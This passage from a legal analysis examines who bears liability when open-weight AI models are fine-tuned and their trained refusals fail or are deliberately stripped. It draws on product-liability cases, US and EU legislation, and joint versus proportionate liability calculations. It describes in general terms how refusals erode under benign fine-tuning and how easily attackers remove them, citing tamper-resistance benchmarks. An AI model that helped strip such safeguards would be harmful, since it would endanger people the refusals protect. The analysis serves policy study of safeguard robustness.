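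In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals let the plaintiff's claim go to a jury because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. The court did not decide whether the manufacturer was liable. The dissenting judge in the lower court had objected that such a ruling would oblige manufacturers to add a second safety device in case someone bypassed the first. New Jersey's courts had already accepted that this might be necessary where normal work requires people to remove a guard repeatedly.

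A filter that a developer supplies with its open weights is much like the forklift's guard. The model runs well without it, and the developer knows many people will leave it off.

Refusals trained into the weights are harder to classify. The developer of an open-weight model usually expects people to fine-tune it, but doesn't invite them to remove the refusals. The neighbour in the garden-shop case would argue that fine-tuning is a normal use and weakens refusals, so the developer built a model for use without them. The developer would answer that it permitted fine-tuning without intending the side effects.

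A later case may suit her better. In 2004 a rotating shaft on a machine for digging post holes caught the jacket of 16-year-old Jessica Bowers and severed her arm. The machine had come with a plastic shield over the dangerous part. The machine's owner, a grape farmer, dug 1,000 to 2,000 holes a year, and the shield sometimes hit the ground and broke. He reattached it several times with larger washers, then took it off for good. A new shield cost $40, but he said it was "only going to get bent up, broke up, and tore off again".

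Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, upheld a verdict of $8.8 million for Bowers. The jury had assigned 67% of the liability to the companies that designed and sold the machine, 30% to the farmer and 3% to her stepfather, who was operating it. The companies relied on *Robinson*, but the farmer had removed a shield that no longer worked rather than disabling a working one, and the jury could find that the shield's weakness was a defect from the start. An engineer who helped design the machine admitted that the shield had occasionally touched the ground in field trials, yet nobody had tested how much ground contact it could withstand.

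The neighbour could make a similar argument about the refusals. The software firm wasn't trying to get around them, and they failed during an ordinary use of the model. Researchers had already published evidence that harmless training data can cause such failures. If the developer never tested the refusals after routine fine-tuning, its position would resemble that of the companies that never tested the shield against the ground.

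The developer might respond that the software firm should have checked and repaired the refusals, perhaps with a tool such as SafeTune. The digger companies made the same point about the $40 shield. Abdus-Salaam accepted that owners have to maintain their machines, but not that they must keep replacing a defective part, however cheap it is. She also declined to require every safety device to last as long as the product. A developer therefore wouldn't have to promise that the refusals would be permanent, but it might have to show that they could survive the kind of fine-tuning it expected.

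The one dissenting judge thought *Robinson* obviously applied. He wrote that nobody would hesitate to make the farmer pay if the designer and the farmer had been equally rich, and he called the jury's division of fault "soak-the-rich fact-finding". The same suspicion would arise if a jury divided fault between a small software firm and a large AI company.

Together, the New York cases would make an upstream developer more likely to pay damages after careless fine-tuning than after deliberate removal of safeguards. Current safeguards also withstand careless fine-tuning better, so this kind of liability might at least reward improvements that developers can make.

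### Warnings

A manufacturer that isn't liable for its product's design may still have to warn people. In 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently come to the United States, lost his hand in a grinder after a week working in a supermarket's meat department. The manufacturer, Hobart, had attached a guard to the grinder with three rivets, but the supermarket had forced it off. Hobart had sold the grinder without a warning against removing the guard. It began putting that warning on new grinders in 1962 and later learned that other owners were removing their guards.

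The trial judge dismissed the design claim but let the jury consider the missing warning. The jury put 5% of the liability on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket, and a second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury. New York's highest court confirmed that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when a modification defeats the design claim. The federal appeals court then upheld the verdict, reasoning that even if everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous, a new worker may not know that a guard exists.

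Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, attack this decision as an unfortunate extension of the law. Bowbeer was a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M and Killoran a partner in a law firm. They point out that Liriano couldn't read English, so a printed label might not have helped him. Victims can still lose on this ground under New York law. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a 2024 decision in which the same appeals court rejected both the design and warning claims of a butcher's apprentice whose colleagues had removed a guard to work faster.

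A warning is by far the cheapest precaution for an AI developer. The developer could state in the model's documentation that fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken the refusals, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again before use. The software firm might well have followed this advice. But if a court accepts the warning as sufficient, the developer has no further reason to make the refusals last. A warning also does nothing to stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, and he may learn from it how easily he can do so.

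The upstream developer's warning may also never reach a firm that fine-tunes a copy of a copy, because documentation shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

### Whether a better safeguard would have prevented the harm

Even if the developer was careless, the victim has to show that its carelessness caused her injury. A developer will often argue that the modifier's act broke the chain of causation. This argument is weak if the modifier did exactly what the safeguard was meant to prevent. Under a long-standing principle of American negligence law, someone else's crime doesn't relieve a careless party of liability if the risk of that crime is what made the party's conduct careless. The dissenting judge in *Robinson* compared selling the moulding machine to giving a loaded gun to a young boy.

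Proving that a better safeguard would have made a difference is much harder. Suppose a developer could have reduced the chance of a harmful answer after innocent fine-tuning from 35% to 26%. (These figures are CRL's average harm scores from TamperBench, treated here as probabilities.) The safeguard would have prevented nine of every 35 harmful answers, or about a quarter. A claimant normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented her injury, and a one-in-four chance falls well short. She could meet that standard only if the safeguard would have cut the risk by more than half, to below 17.5%.

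If courts applied the standard strictly, a developer could ignore any number of modest improvements without paying for the accidents they would have prevented. A victim would be even worse off if the harm came from hostile fine-tuning, which no model in TamperBench withstood.

Courts don't always require strict proof of causation, as Ramakrishnan shows. Guido Calabresi, the scholar of accident costs, ruled as a federal judge in *Zuchowicz* that a jury may infer causation when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens. The court in *Liriano* relied on the same idea and left it to Hobart to prove that a warning would have been useless. Under this approach, the neighbour could get the case to a jury with evidence that the developer had neglected a worthwhile safeguard, and the developer would have to explain why it wouldn't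 have helped.

The victim must also show which model the wrongdoer used, which is harder with open weights because the developer has no records of their use. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since a court can treat choosing a riskier form of release as careless in itself, but strict liability does not, because the developer's reasons for its choice are irrelevant.

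### When no safer design exists

Claims about defective design usually depend on comparing the product with a safer one. Under California's standard jury instructions, for example, jurors weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design at the time of manufacture. In *Robinson* the safer design was a $200 pair of buttons, and in *Hoover* it was a steel shield.

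There may be no alternative method that makes refusals survive determined tampering. A victim's expert would have to name a method the developer should have used, and the developer's expert would answer with test results showing that the method barely changes the worst case or ruins the model. On that evidence the developer should win, however dangerous the modified model is.

This gives developers a reason not to research lasting safeguards. As long as nobody knows how to build one, no developer is liable for leaving it out. The first company to build one proves that it is feasible, and a victim can then cite its absence in a claim against any developer that releases a model without it, including the inventor. A company that cared only about its legal costs would let somebody else do the research. Academics and government institutes don't have this disincentive, so their work could do more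 to create liability than anything the developers publish.

Filtering is different because a victim can point to *Deep Ignorance* as a working example. A developer that released a model able to help with a biological weapon, and hadn't filtered its training data, would have to explain why not. It could reply that the experiment covered only small models. The neighbour couldn't argue that the developer should have filtered its data, because the danger of mixing household products is widely known.

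The only remaining alternative that certainly exists is for the developer to have kept the weights on its own servers and monitored their use. A court might decide that this is a different product rather than a safer design of the same one, much as a bus isn't a safer design of a motorcycle. People choose open weights because they can run them privately, study them and change them. If a court did accept hosting as an alternative design, it would have to weigh those benefits against the harm across every use of the model.

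A plaintiff can argue more directly under negligence law that releasing the model was itself unreasonable. Ramakrishnan discusses this argument for models that behave dangerously without anyone misusing them. He argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing such a model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger. The same reasoning could apply to a model that anyone can easily make dangerous. But a developer that lost such a case would learn to withhold its weights without learning how to build a better safeguard.

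### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would make every AI system a product, with no exception for free or open-source releases. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing and any unexpected skills the system develops. A foreign developer would have to appoint a U.S. agent to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue the Chinese companies behind many open-weight models.

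Under the bill, a victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. She could also sue under strict liability if the system was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". To win on careless design, she would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill doesn't expressly require this for strict liability, so she might win on that claim even if nobody yet knew how to build a lasting safeguard. Courts could still ask for an alternative, though, when deciding whether the system was unreasonably dangerous.

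Under the bill, a developer would escape strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". The bill defines this as a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer had "not authorized or reasonably anticipated". This most naturally means that the developer must neither have authorised the change nor had reason to expect it. On that reading, the exemption would rarely help the developer of an open-weight model, because everybody in the field expects someone to remove its refusals. This is nearly the reverse of *Robinson*, where the manufacturer's knowledge of the hole made no difference.

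The wording could also be read to mean that a developer avoids liability if it hadn't authorised the change. A developer could then protect itself with a line in its licence that forbids removing the safeguards. Developers would spend very different amounts on tamper resistance under the two readings, and Congress could settle which one applies by changing a few words.

A deployer would become liable as if it were a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Neither provision clearly covers the garden-shop case. The software firm changed the model deliberately, but probably in a way the upstream developer expected, and it didn't mean to weaken the refusals. The definition of substantial modification also mentions only changes by deployers, meaning people who use or operate a system. It isn't clear whether that includes someone who removes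 a model's safeguards and only publishes the new weights.

If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. A deployer that had done nothing wrong could leave the case once a solvent developer had joined it. If both had contributed to the harm, the U.S. Senate bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. The wording is odd because joint-and-several liability normally isn't limited to a party's own portion. A court might well read it as proportionate liability.

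### The European directive

From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so models already on sale by then stay under the older rules. Hacker and Holweg explain that it compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. The neighbour's injuries qualify, but someone defamed by a chatbot would have to rely on national law.

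The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As in American law, a company that publishes weights to support a paid service will have trouble using this exclusion. A business that builds excluded software into a commercial product is itself liable for the software's defects, so the garden chain's customers and neighbours would still have someone to sue.

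Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. The new manufacturer can avoid liability for defects in parts it didn't affect. The original manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes it authorises or consents to.

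A company that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer on its own servers has plainly consented to the change. The publisher of an open-weight model can argue that it had no control over the model after the download, though a claimant might answer that a licence to modify the model amounts to consent. If courts accept the publisher's argument, the directive will treat a developer that kept some control more harshly than one that gave up all control.

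If the upstream developer's model was defective, a modifier's contribution to the accident won't reduce what the victim can collect from the developer. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any of them. The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technical for a victim to prove. These rules help a victim who can establish that fragile refusals are a defect, but the directive doesn't directly address whether they are.

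Its time limit could also matter. Claims generally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, and a substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. A developer could therefore face claims about a safeguard years after attackers learned to remove it.

### How large a change has to be

Both the directive and the Senate bill depend on which modifications count as substantial. For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office proposed a test based on computing power, under which a modifier takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computation that went into the original. Hardly any fine-tuning would reach this threshold, and a person could remove every refusal from a model while staying far below it.

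Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier would have to look systematically for ways the change could cause harm, and if it found a major new risk, the modification would count as substantial however little computation it took. They would treat any change to the weights that disables refusals as substantial. They would also count fine-tuning on hate speech, but usually not fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data. They also argue that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the directive.

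The garden-shop chats show how this test could fail. They contained nothing harmful, so a firm that only looked through its data would probably conclude that the change was minor. Hacker and Holweg recognise that even a little fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Their test would work here only if the scan included asking the modified model dangerous questions, which would also have prevented the accident.

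Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects to treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model will do and how risky it is. Under Zhang's proposal, liability would depend on each party's ability to control the risk, and the duty of care would last throughout the fine-tuning process. Training data would carry separate liability, and an objective test would determine whether someone should have foreseen a new capability. Fine-tuners would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

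This would make the software firm mainly liable for the garden-shop accident, which is probably right if the firm was the cheapest cost avoider. The records would also help a victim's lawyer work out who had done what. But an anonymous modifier who removes refusals on purpose is unlikely to keep records. Shifting more of the liability to the modifier gives the upstream developer less reason to prepare for such people.

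Hacker and Holweg's proposal for dividing responsibility between the original developer and the modifier has the same weakness. They would ask the original model the question that led to the harm. If it doesn't produce the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, the modification must be the cause, and only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable. If both parties contributed, the victim may be able to recover full damages from either.

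Suppose the original garden-shop model suggests the dangerous mixture once in 10,000 attempts and the modified one does so 500 times in 10,000. Under a test that examines only the unmodified model, the software firm alone would be liable. If the developer had spent a million dollars on sturdier refusals, so that the modified model gave the answer only 50 times, the developer would have prevented nine-tenths of the harm but saved nothing in damages, because it would have owed none either way. The test therefore rewards developers for refusals that work at release, but not for making them withstand later modification.

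A court could correct this by borrowing from *Hoover* and testing the original model under conditions its developer should have expected. An expert would fine-tune a fresh copy on a different harmless set of customer chats and then ask about the wasps. If the refusals failed again, the weakness was probably in the model from the start, but if the model still refused, something the software firm did more likely caused the problem. Hacker and Holweg's view allows this approach, since they accept that general negligence law can require safeguards against foreseeable changes to a product. With an open-weight model, either side could run the test without the other's permission.

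## How joint and proportionate liability divide the bill

When several parties are liable for the same injury and all of them can pay, joint and proportionate liability usually leave each with the same final bill. The two rules differ when one party has no money or cannot be found, which will often be true of those who modify AI models.

Suppose a modified model causes a loss of $100 million, and a jury puts 36% of the responsibility on the upstream developer and 64% on the modifier. The victim did nothing wrong, and the developer can pay any amount. Leaving out legal costs, the parties end up as follows:

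| Rule | What the modifier can pay | Developer pays | Modifier pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Its full share | $36m | $64m | $100m |
| Joint and several | $36m | $64m | $36m | $100m |
| Joint and several | Nothing | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| Proportionate | Its full share | $36m | $64m | $100m |
| Proportionate | $36m | $36m | $36m | $72m |
| Proportionate | Nothing | $36m | $0 | $36m |

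Under joint liability, the developer bears its own share plus any part of the modifier's $64 million that it can't recover from the modifier in contribution. Under proportionate liability, the victim bears that unrecovered part, so she is left $64 million short if the modifier has no money.

In general, let H be the loss, s the developer's share of responsibility and A the amount the modifier can pay. The developer's final bill is

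H − min(A, (1 − s)H) under joint liability, and sH under proportionate liability.

A modifier's assets don't grow with the damage it causes. If the loss were $1 billion and the modifier still had $36 million, a jointly liable developer would pay $964 million, or 96% of the total, despite having only 36% of the responsibility. For very large losses, the jury's percentages hardly affect what the developer pays.

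Contribution can also fail when the modifier has plenty of money. Under Texas's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant has no right of contribution against anyone who has settled with the victim. Suppose a Texas jury awards $100 million and assigns the developer 60% of the responsibility, which is enough to make it jointly liable. If the modifier has already settled for $5 million, the developer can owe the remaining $95 million, although the modifier's share would have been $40 million. A victim with a good case against a rich developer can therefore accept a small settlement from the modifier and still recover the rest from the developer.

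### Who should bear the missing $64 million

The usual argument for joint liability is that the victim is the only party who did nothing wrong. If the modifier can't pay its $64 million, either the victim or the developer has to bear that loss, and the developer at least helped cause the injury.

Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, argues that the percentages a jury assigns are its judgement about how to share the damages, not a measure of how much of the injury each party caused. The developer will object that it caused only 36% of the harm, but if a better safeguard would have prevented the accident, the developer's carelessness was a cause of all of the harm, and so was the modifier's.

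Bublick quotes a Pennsylvania lawyer, Jay Silverblatt, who told legislators about five boys throwing rocks. One rock breaks a neighbour's window. Silverblatt said his mother would have made him buy the whole window and then take the matter up with the other four. (The story is less helpful than he intended, since he might not have thrown the rock that broke it. A developer whose safeguard failed has a weaker excuse.)

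The case against joint liability is strongest when the solvent party did very little wrong. A developer with 1% of the responsibility could owe the full $100 million, and victims have an incentive to look for a rich defendant with a small share of the fault. The New Zealand Government said several groups had complained that joint liability made them pay more than their "fair share" for leaking homes. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Liability of Multiple Defendants* nevertheless recommended keeping the rule in 2014, and the government agreed.

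Arizona abolished joint liability for most cases from 1988 because solvent defendants had been paying insolvent defendants' shares. Myers, in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona*, argues that the legislature replaced one injustice with a comparable one, since victims now bear that loss. Bublick cites a count from the early 2000s of sixteen American states that had moved entirely to proportionate liability, while many others had adopted it for particular kinds of cases.

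The complaint that joint liability can make a defendant pay the whole bill for a minor fault seems weaker when an AI developer carelessly let strangers who can't pay do great damage. It seems stronger when the developer took nearly every reasonable precaution and a jury found one small lapse. Any single rule will be unfair in one of these situations, which helps explain why many states have compromised between joint and proportionate liability.

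### Thresholds and unpaid shares

One compromise makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of responsibility exceeds a threshold, which in Texas is generally 50%. If the modifier had no money, the developer in the example would pay $36 million at 36% of the responsibility, $50 million at 50%, and $100 million at 51%. No jury can measure responsibility finely enough to tell 50% from 51%.

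New York applies its threshold only to non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade* (Sebok, 2008) explains that a defendant less than 50% at fault can still owe all of the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. If half of the $100 million were economic loss, the developer would pay that $50 million plus 36% of the other $50 million, for a total of $68 million. If the modifier had no money, the victim would not recover the remaining $32 million.

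Another compromise, used in the Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a model law that Bublick discusses, starts with separate shares and redistributes whatever the victim can't collect. The victim has to absorb some of the unpaid share only if she was partly at fault. An innocent victim with one solvent defendant can therefore recover as much as she would under joint liability, although she may have to go back to court to get it.

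The details of these rules can greatly change what a defendant pays. The Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages* contains both a 50% threshold for joint liability and a general rule for redistributing unpaid shares. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the redistribution rule can't make a defendant who is only proportionately liable pay more than its own share. The developer with 36% of the fault would therefore pay $36 million in an ordinary negligence case.

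For products, however, Minnesota redistributes an unpaid share among the other businesses in the chain of manufacture and distribution, with none of it falling on the victim. Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* notes that the 2014 decision did not change this rule, so companies that sold a bankrupt manufacturer's insulation could still have to cover the manufacturer's share. If a court treated the AI model as a product and the modifier as part of its chain of manufacture, the developer's bill would rise from $36 million to $100 million. A software firm preparing a model for a customer fits that chain more easily than a stranger who downloaded the weights and stripped out the refusals. Connecticut also has a separate rule for products. It redistributes unpaid shares in negligence cases but keeps ordinary joint liability for products, according to a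 chart by the law firm White and Williams.

A solvent deployer can reduce what the developer pays. Suppose the jury assigns 36% of the fault to the developer, 44% to the software firm and 20% to the garden chain, and the firm is bankrupt. If the court splits the firm's $44 million between the other two in proportion to their shares, the developer pays about $64.3 million and the garden chain about $35.7 million.

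### When someone meant to cause the harm

The 36% in the example so far is an assumption. Juries have to set such a percentage even when one party was careless and another was vicious, but for most of American legal history courts didn't let them compare the two. That began to change after many states limited joint liability in the 1980s. A careless defendant then stood to avoid paying most of the damages if it could blame a criminal.

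Bublick's main example is *Brandon v. County of Richardson*. Teena Brandon reported a rape to the county sheriff's department in Nebraska, which did not try to arrest the two attackers, although they had threatened murder. Within a week they killed Brandon. In the family's negligence case against the county, the trial court set non-economic damages at $80,000 and assigned 85% of the responsibility for them to the murderers and 1% to Brandon. It ordered the county to pay $17,360.97, about a fifth of the total loss. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the division, holding that state law didn't allow responsibility to be split between careless and intentional wrongdoers.

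If somebody deliberately used a modified model to hurt people, the upstream developer might not get a division as favorable as the trial court's, because jurors don't always put most of the responsibility on the criminal. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, a New York jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority, which ran the buildings, and 32% on the bombers. The Port Authority had received repeated warnings, and experts agreed that closing the public garage would have removed some of the risk. Because its share was over 50%, the Port Authority could be required to pay all the damages, which the plaintiffs thought might reach $100 million.

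The Port Authority's lawyer said the verdict stood "logic, rationality and reason on its head", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Port Authority found negligent in '93 bombing in New York*. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2008. JURIST's *Port Authority not liable for 1993 World Trade Center bombing* (2011) reports that New York's highest court later ruled that the Port Authority wasn't liable at all because it had governmental immunity, a defense that wouldn't help an AI company. Jurors might judge a developer that ignored warnings and released its weights much as they judged the Port Authority.

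The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, proposes a rule for such cases in its Restatement of Torts, which courts often consult but don't have to follow. Under section 14, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the "specific risk of an intentional tort" is also liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share of the damages. An intentional tort is a deliberate civil wrong, such as an assault. Without the rule, a business that neglected its duty to guard against attackers could avoid paying most of the damages by blaming the attacker.

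The rule is narrow. In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver deliberately rams another car, and the victim suffers a serious injury because her airbag is defective. The manufacturer pays only its own share, because airbags guard against crashes in general and not specifically against deliberate ones. Bublick points out that if the victim's car had instead skidded on ice into a tree, causing the same injury, the manufacturer would have owed everything, so the victim gets less because a criminal was also involved.

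A poisoner's victim would argue that an AI model's refusals exist to stop people like the poisoner. The developer would compare the refusals to the airbag, because they also protect innocent customers with wasps in the wall. The victim's argument seems better if she complains that the refusals were too easy to remove on purpose, because protection against deliberate removal mainly guards against people with bad intentions.

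Even then, the rule might not cover everyone's share. Someone who strips a model's refusals and posts it online acts deliberately but may not mean to hurt anyone. Suppose the jury assigns 36% to the developer, 14% to a reckless modifier and 50% to the poisoner, and only the developer can pay. In a state that otherwise used proportionate liability, the developer would owe its own $36 million and the poisoner's $50 million under section 14, but the victim would not recover the modifier's $14 million.

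Some states reject the rule altogether. Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) reproduces an Indiana Supreme Court decision that let a jury assign fault to a criminal in a case against a property owner who had a duty to protect a customer. The court refused to adopt section 14 because Indiana had abolished both joint liability and contribution for such cases, and it would have been odd to make the owner pay the criminal's share without letting him claim it back. The court said a jury could still assign the careless owner a larger percentage of fault than the criminal. In a state like Indiana, a poisoner's victim and the developer would mainly dispute the developer's percentage.

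### When nobody can identify the modifier

A jointly liable developer can't sue an anonymous modifier for contribution, but a proportionately liable developer may still benefit from blaming one. Texas lets a defendant name an unknown criminal as a responsible third party, as "John Doe" or "Jane Doe", if the facts suggest a reasonable probability that the person's act was criminal. The jury can then assign that person a percentage of responsibility.

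If Doe is assigned 64% of the responsibility, the developer owes $36 million and the victim's claim for the other $64 million is against someone nobody can find. The Texas provision fits an anonymous poisoner better than someone who anonymously modifies a model, because removing a model's refusals isn't necessarily a crime. Bublick suggests that states could leave unknown people out of the division. A developer that was the only identifiable wrongdoer would then bear the whole loss, as it would under joint liability.

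### When nobody can identify the base model

A victim may also be unable to prove which developer's model the modified one was based on, particularly if the wrongdoer ran a private copy and deleted it. Normally this defeats her claim. The Supreme Court of California created an important exception in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

Judith Sindell developed a tumour and blamed DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant with her to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and so many years had passed that nobody could tell whose pills her mother took. The court let Sindell proceed if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then owe damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing it didn't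 make DES until after Sindell was born.

The *Sindell* court started from an older case, *Summers v. Tice*, in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. Both hunters were jointly liable for the full loss. The *Sindell* court thought it unfair to extend this rule to five defendants out of some 200 possible culprits. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California confirmed that companies in market-share cases pay only their own percentages. If three developers accounted for 50%, 30% and 10% of the relevant models, the victim of a $100 million accident could recover $50 million, $30 million and $10 million from them, and would bear the remaining $10 million.

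Market share is a sensible measure of responsibility only if the products are about equally dangerous. DES was the same drug whoever made it, but AI models differ in what they know and in how easily people can remove their refusals. A developer whose safeguards prevented most accidents would pay as much per download as one with no safeguards. A court could adjust the shares using results from tests such as TamperBench, but the calculation would be much less simple than the one in *Sindell*. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one download can supply thousands of people or none.

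*Summers* might be more useful if experts could narrow the possibilities to two models. If both developers had been careless towards the victim in the same way, a court could hold each jointly liable unless that developer proved that its model didn't cause the harm.

### A model bill for joint liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would settle many of these questions in the victim's favour. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for American states. The bill covers general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control. It would classify these models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

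If such a model was defective and caused harm, any developer, distributor or deployer in its value chain would be jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it. The value chain includes those who trained, modified, released or deployed the model in ways that contributed to the harm. The bill also gives defendants a right of contribution, which would be of little use if none of them could owe more than its own portion. That weakens any argument that "to the extent" limits a defendant's liability to its portion.

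Courts would consider four factors when dividing the loss among the defendants:

- how far each one's contributions to the model's capabilities, configuration or deployment caused the harm
- how far its decisions contributed to the defect
- what access it had to information about the model's behaviour and risks
- how close its actions were to the harm, in time and in function

The bill doesn't weight these factors, and they can conflict. In the garden-shop case, the upstream developer knew most about how the original refusals worked, but the software firm acted later and had access to the modified model. Two juries could reasonably assign very different percentages. The difference would matter a great deal to the defendants, but little to the victim if at least one defendant were solvent.

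The bill's definitions cover more than frontier developers. A business that fine-tunes a covered model for resale counts as a distributor, and anyone who uses such a model, even for their own purposes, counts as a deployer. Read literally, this could make the garden-centre customer jointly liable for his neighbour's injuries if he had carelessly followed the model's advice. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) nevertheless states that liability would fall only on frontier developers, not on start-ups or ordinary software developers.

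The bill would void any contract clause that required others in the chain to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning to cover what it owed. In the $100 million example, a solvent modifier that had promised to pay everything would still owe its $64 million in contribution, but not the developer's $36 million.

The developer would not be treated as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model and the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The alteration would have to change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. Routine fine-tuning would never qualify, and neither would a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". The developer would have to prove that the exception applied, which would be very difficult for open-weight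 models because their developers expect people to remove the refusals.

The bill would also require a court deciding whether a model was defective to consider whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust" against removal by fine-tuning, among other attacks, and whether the developer had tested for such removal before making the weights available. Keeping up with the state of the art wouldn't by itself protect a developer that fell short of the practices in the bill. This weakens but doesn't eliminate the defence that nobody yet knows how to make refusals last, since a jury could still decide that no robust safeguard was reasonably available.

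Other provisions would be hard for publishers of open weights to satisfy. Courts would look at whether people could monitor a model and stop it in time, and developers would have to keep records for at least six years, including logs of the model's behaviour. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. A publisher has no logs from copies running on other people's computers, and it's unclear whether a court would hold their absence against the publisher. The bill would also apply to models released before it took effect if they caused harm afterwards, when the publisher could no longer change the copies in circulation.

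The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a companion bill, treats modifiers differently. It makes frontier developers strictly and jointly liable for disasters such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A developer that released its weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions within five years. Unaffiliated modifiers and deployers that weren't frontier developers would owe nothing under the Act, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The upstream developer could seek contribution under the Act only from other frontier developers. If one company trained a model alone and an outsider modified it, the company would therefore bear the whole loss, even if the outsider was rich.

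## How each rule changes what the developer spends

The Future of Life Institute's bills would often leave the upstream developer with most or all of the loss. Whether that leads to stronger safeguards depends on how the developer's spending changes with its share of the loss.

Suppose that modified versions of a model have a 25% chance of causing a $100 million accident if the developer spends nothing on tamper-resistant safeguards. The expected harm is then $25 million. If the developer spends s million dollars on safeguards, the expected harm in millions falls to

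25/(1 + s)

(Here s is spending, not a share of responsibility.) The first $1 million of spending halves the expected harm, to $12.5 million. The fourth million reduces it from $6.25 million to $5 million, which still saves more than it costs, but a fifth would save only about $0.8 million. The best amount is therefore $4 million, for a combined cost of $9 million in safeguards and expected harm. The formula is optimistic, because it assumes that money buys real protection.

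### Strict liability and the developer's share

A strictly liable developer that bears a fraction f of the loss chooses s to minimise

s + 25f/(1 + s)

which gives s = 5√f − 1. In millions of dollars:

| Share of the loss the developer bears | Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Safeguards plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 36% | 2 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 64% | 3 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
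| 100% | 4 | 5 | 9 |

If the modifier can pay its full share, a developer with 36% of the responsibility spends $2 million on safeguards under both joint and proportionate liability. If the modifier can pay only $36 million of the $100 million loss, a jointly liable developer bears the other 64% and spends $3 million. If the modifier can pay nothing, the jointly liable developer spends $4 million. A proportionately liable developer spends $2 million in every case.

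Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, summarise their 1989 and 1990 models of two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. They reach the same conclusion, that under strict liability the firms take the same care whether liability is joint or separate, as long as both can pay.

That conclusion assumes that a victim who can win against one party can win against both. In another of their examples, a victim has a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants and a 50% chance of beating each. Under proportionate liability she can expect $50. Under joint liability she can expect $75 if the two outcomes are independent, because beating either defendant lets her collect the full $100. Each defendant's expected loss rises from $25 to $37.50, even though both can afford to pay. In the safeguard example, raising the developer's share from 25% to 37.5% would increase its spending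 from $1.5 million to about $2.1 million.

The outcomes of the two claims can plausibly be independent when the claims depend on different facts, such as how the developer trained its refusals and whether the software firm checked its work. If both claims depend on the same disputed fact, such as whether the model gave the advice, joint liability loses this extra effect.

### Shares that add up to one

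Under strict liability, the developer in the example spends too little on safeguards even when everyone can pay damages, because it bears the full cost of a safeguard but gets only 36% of the benefit.

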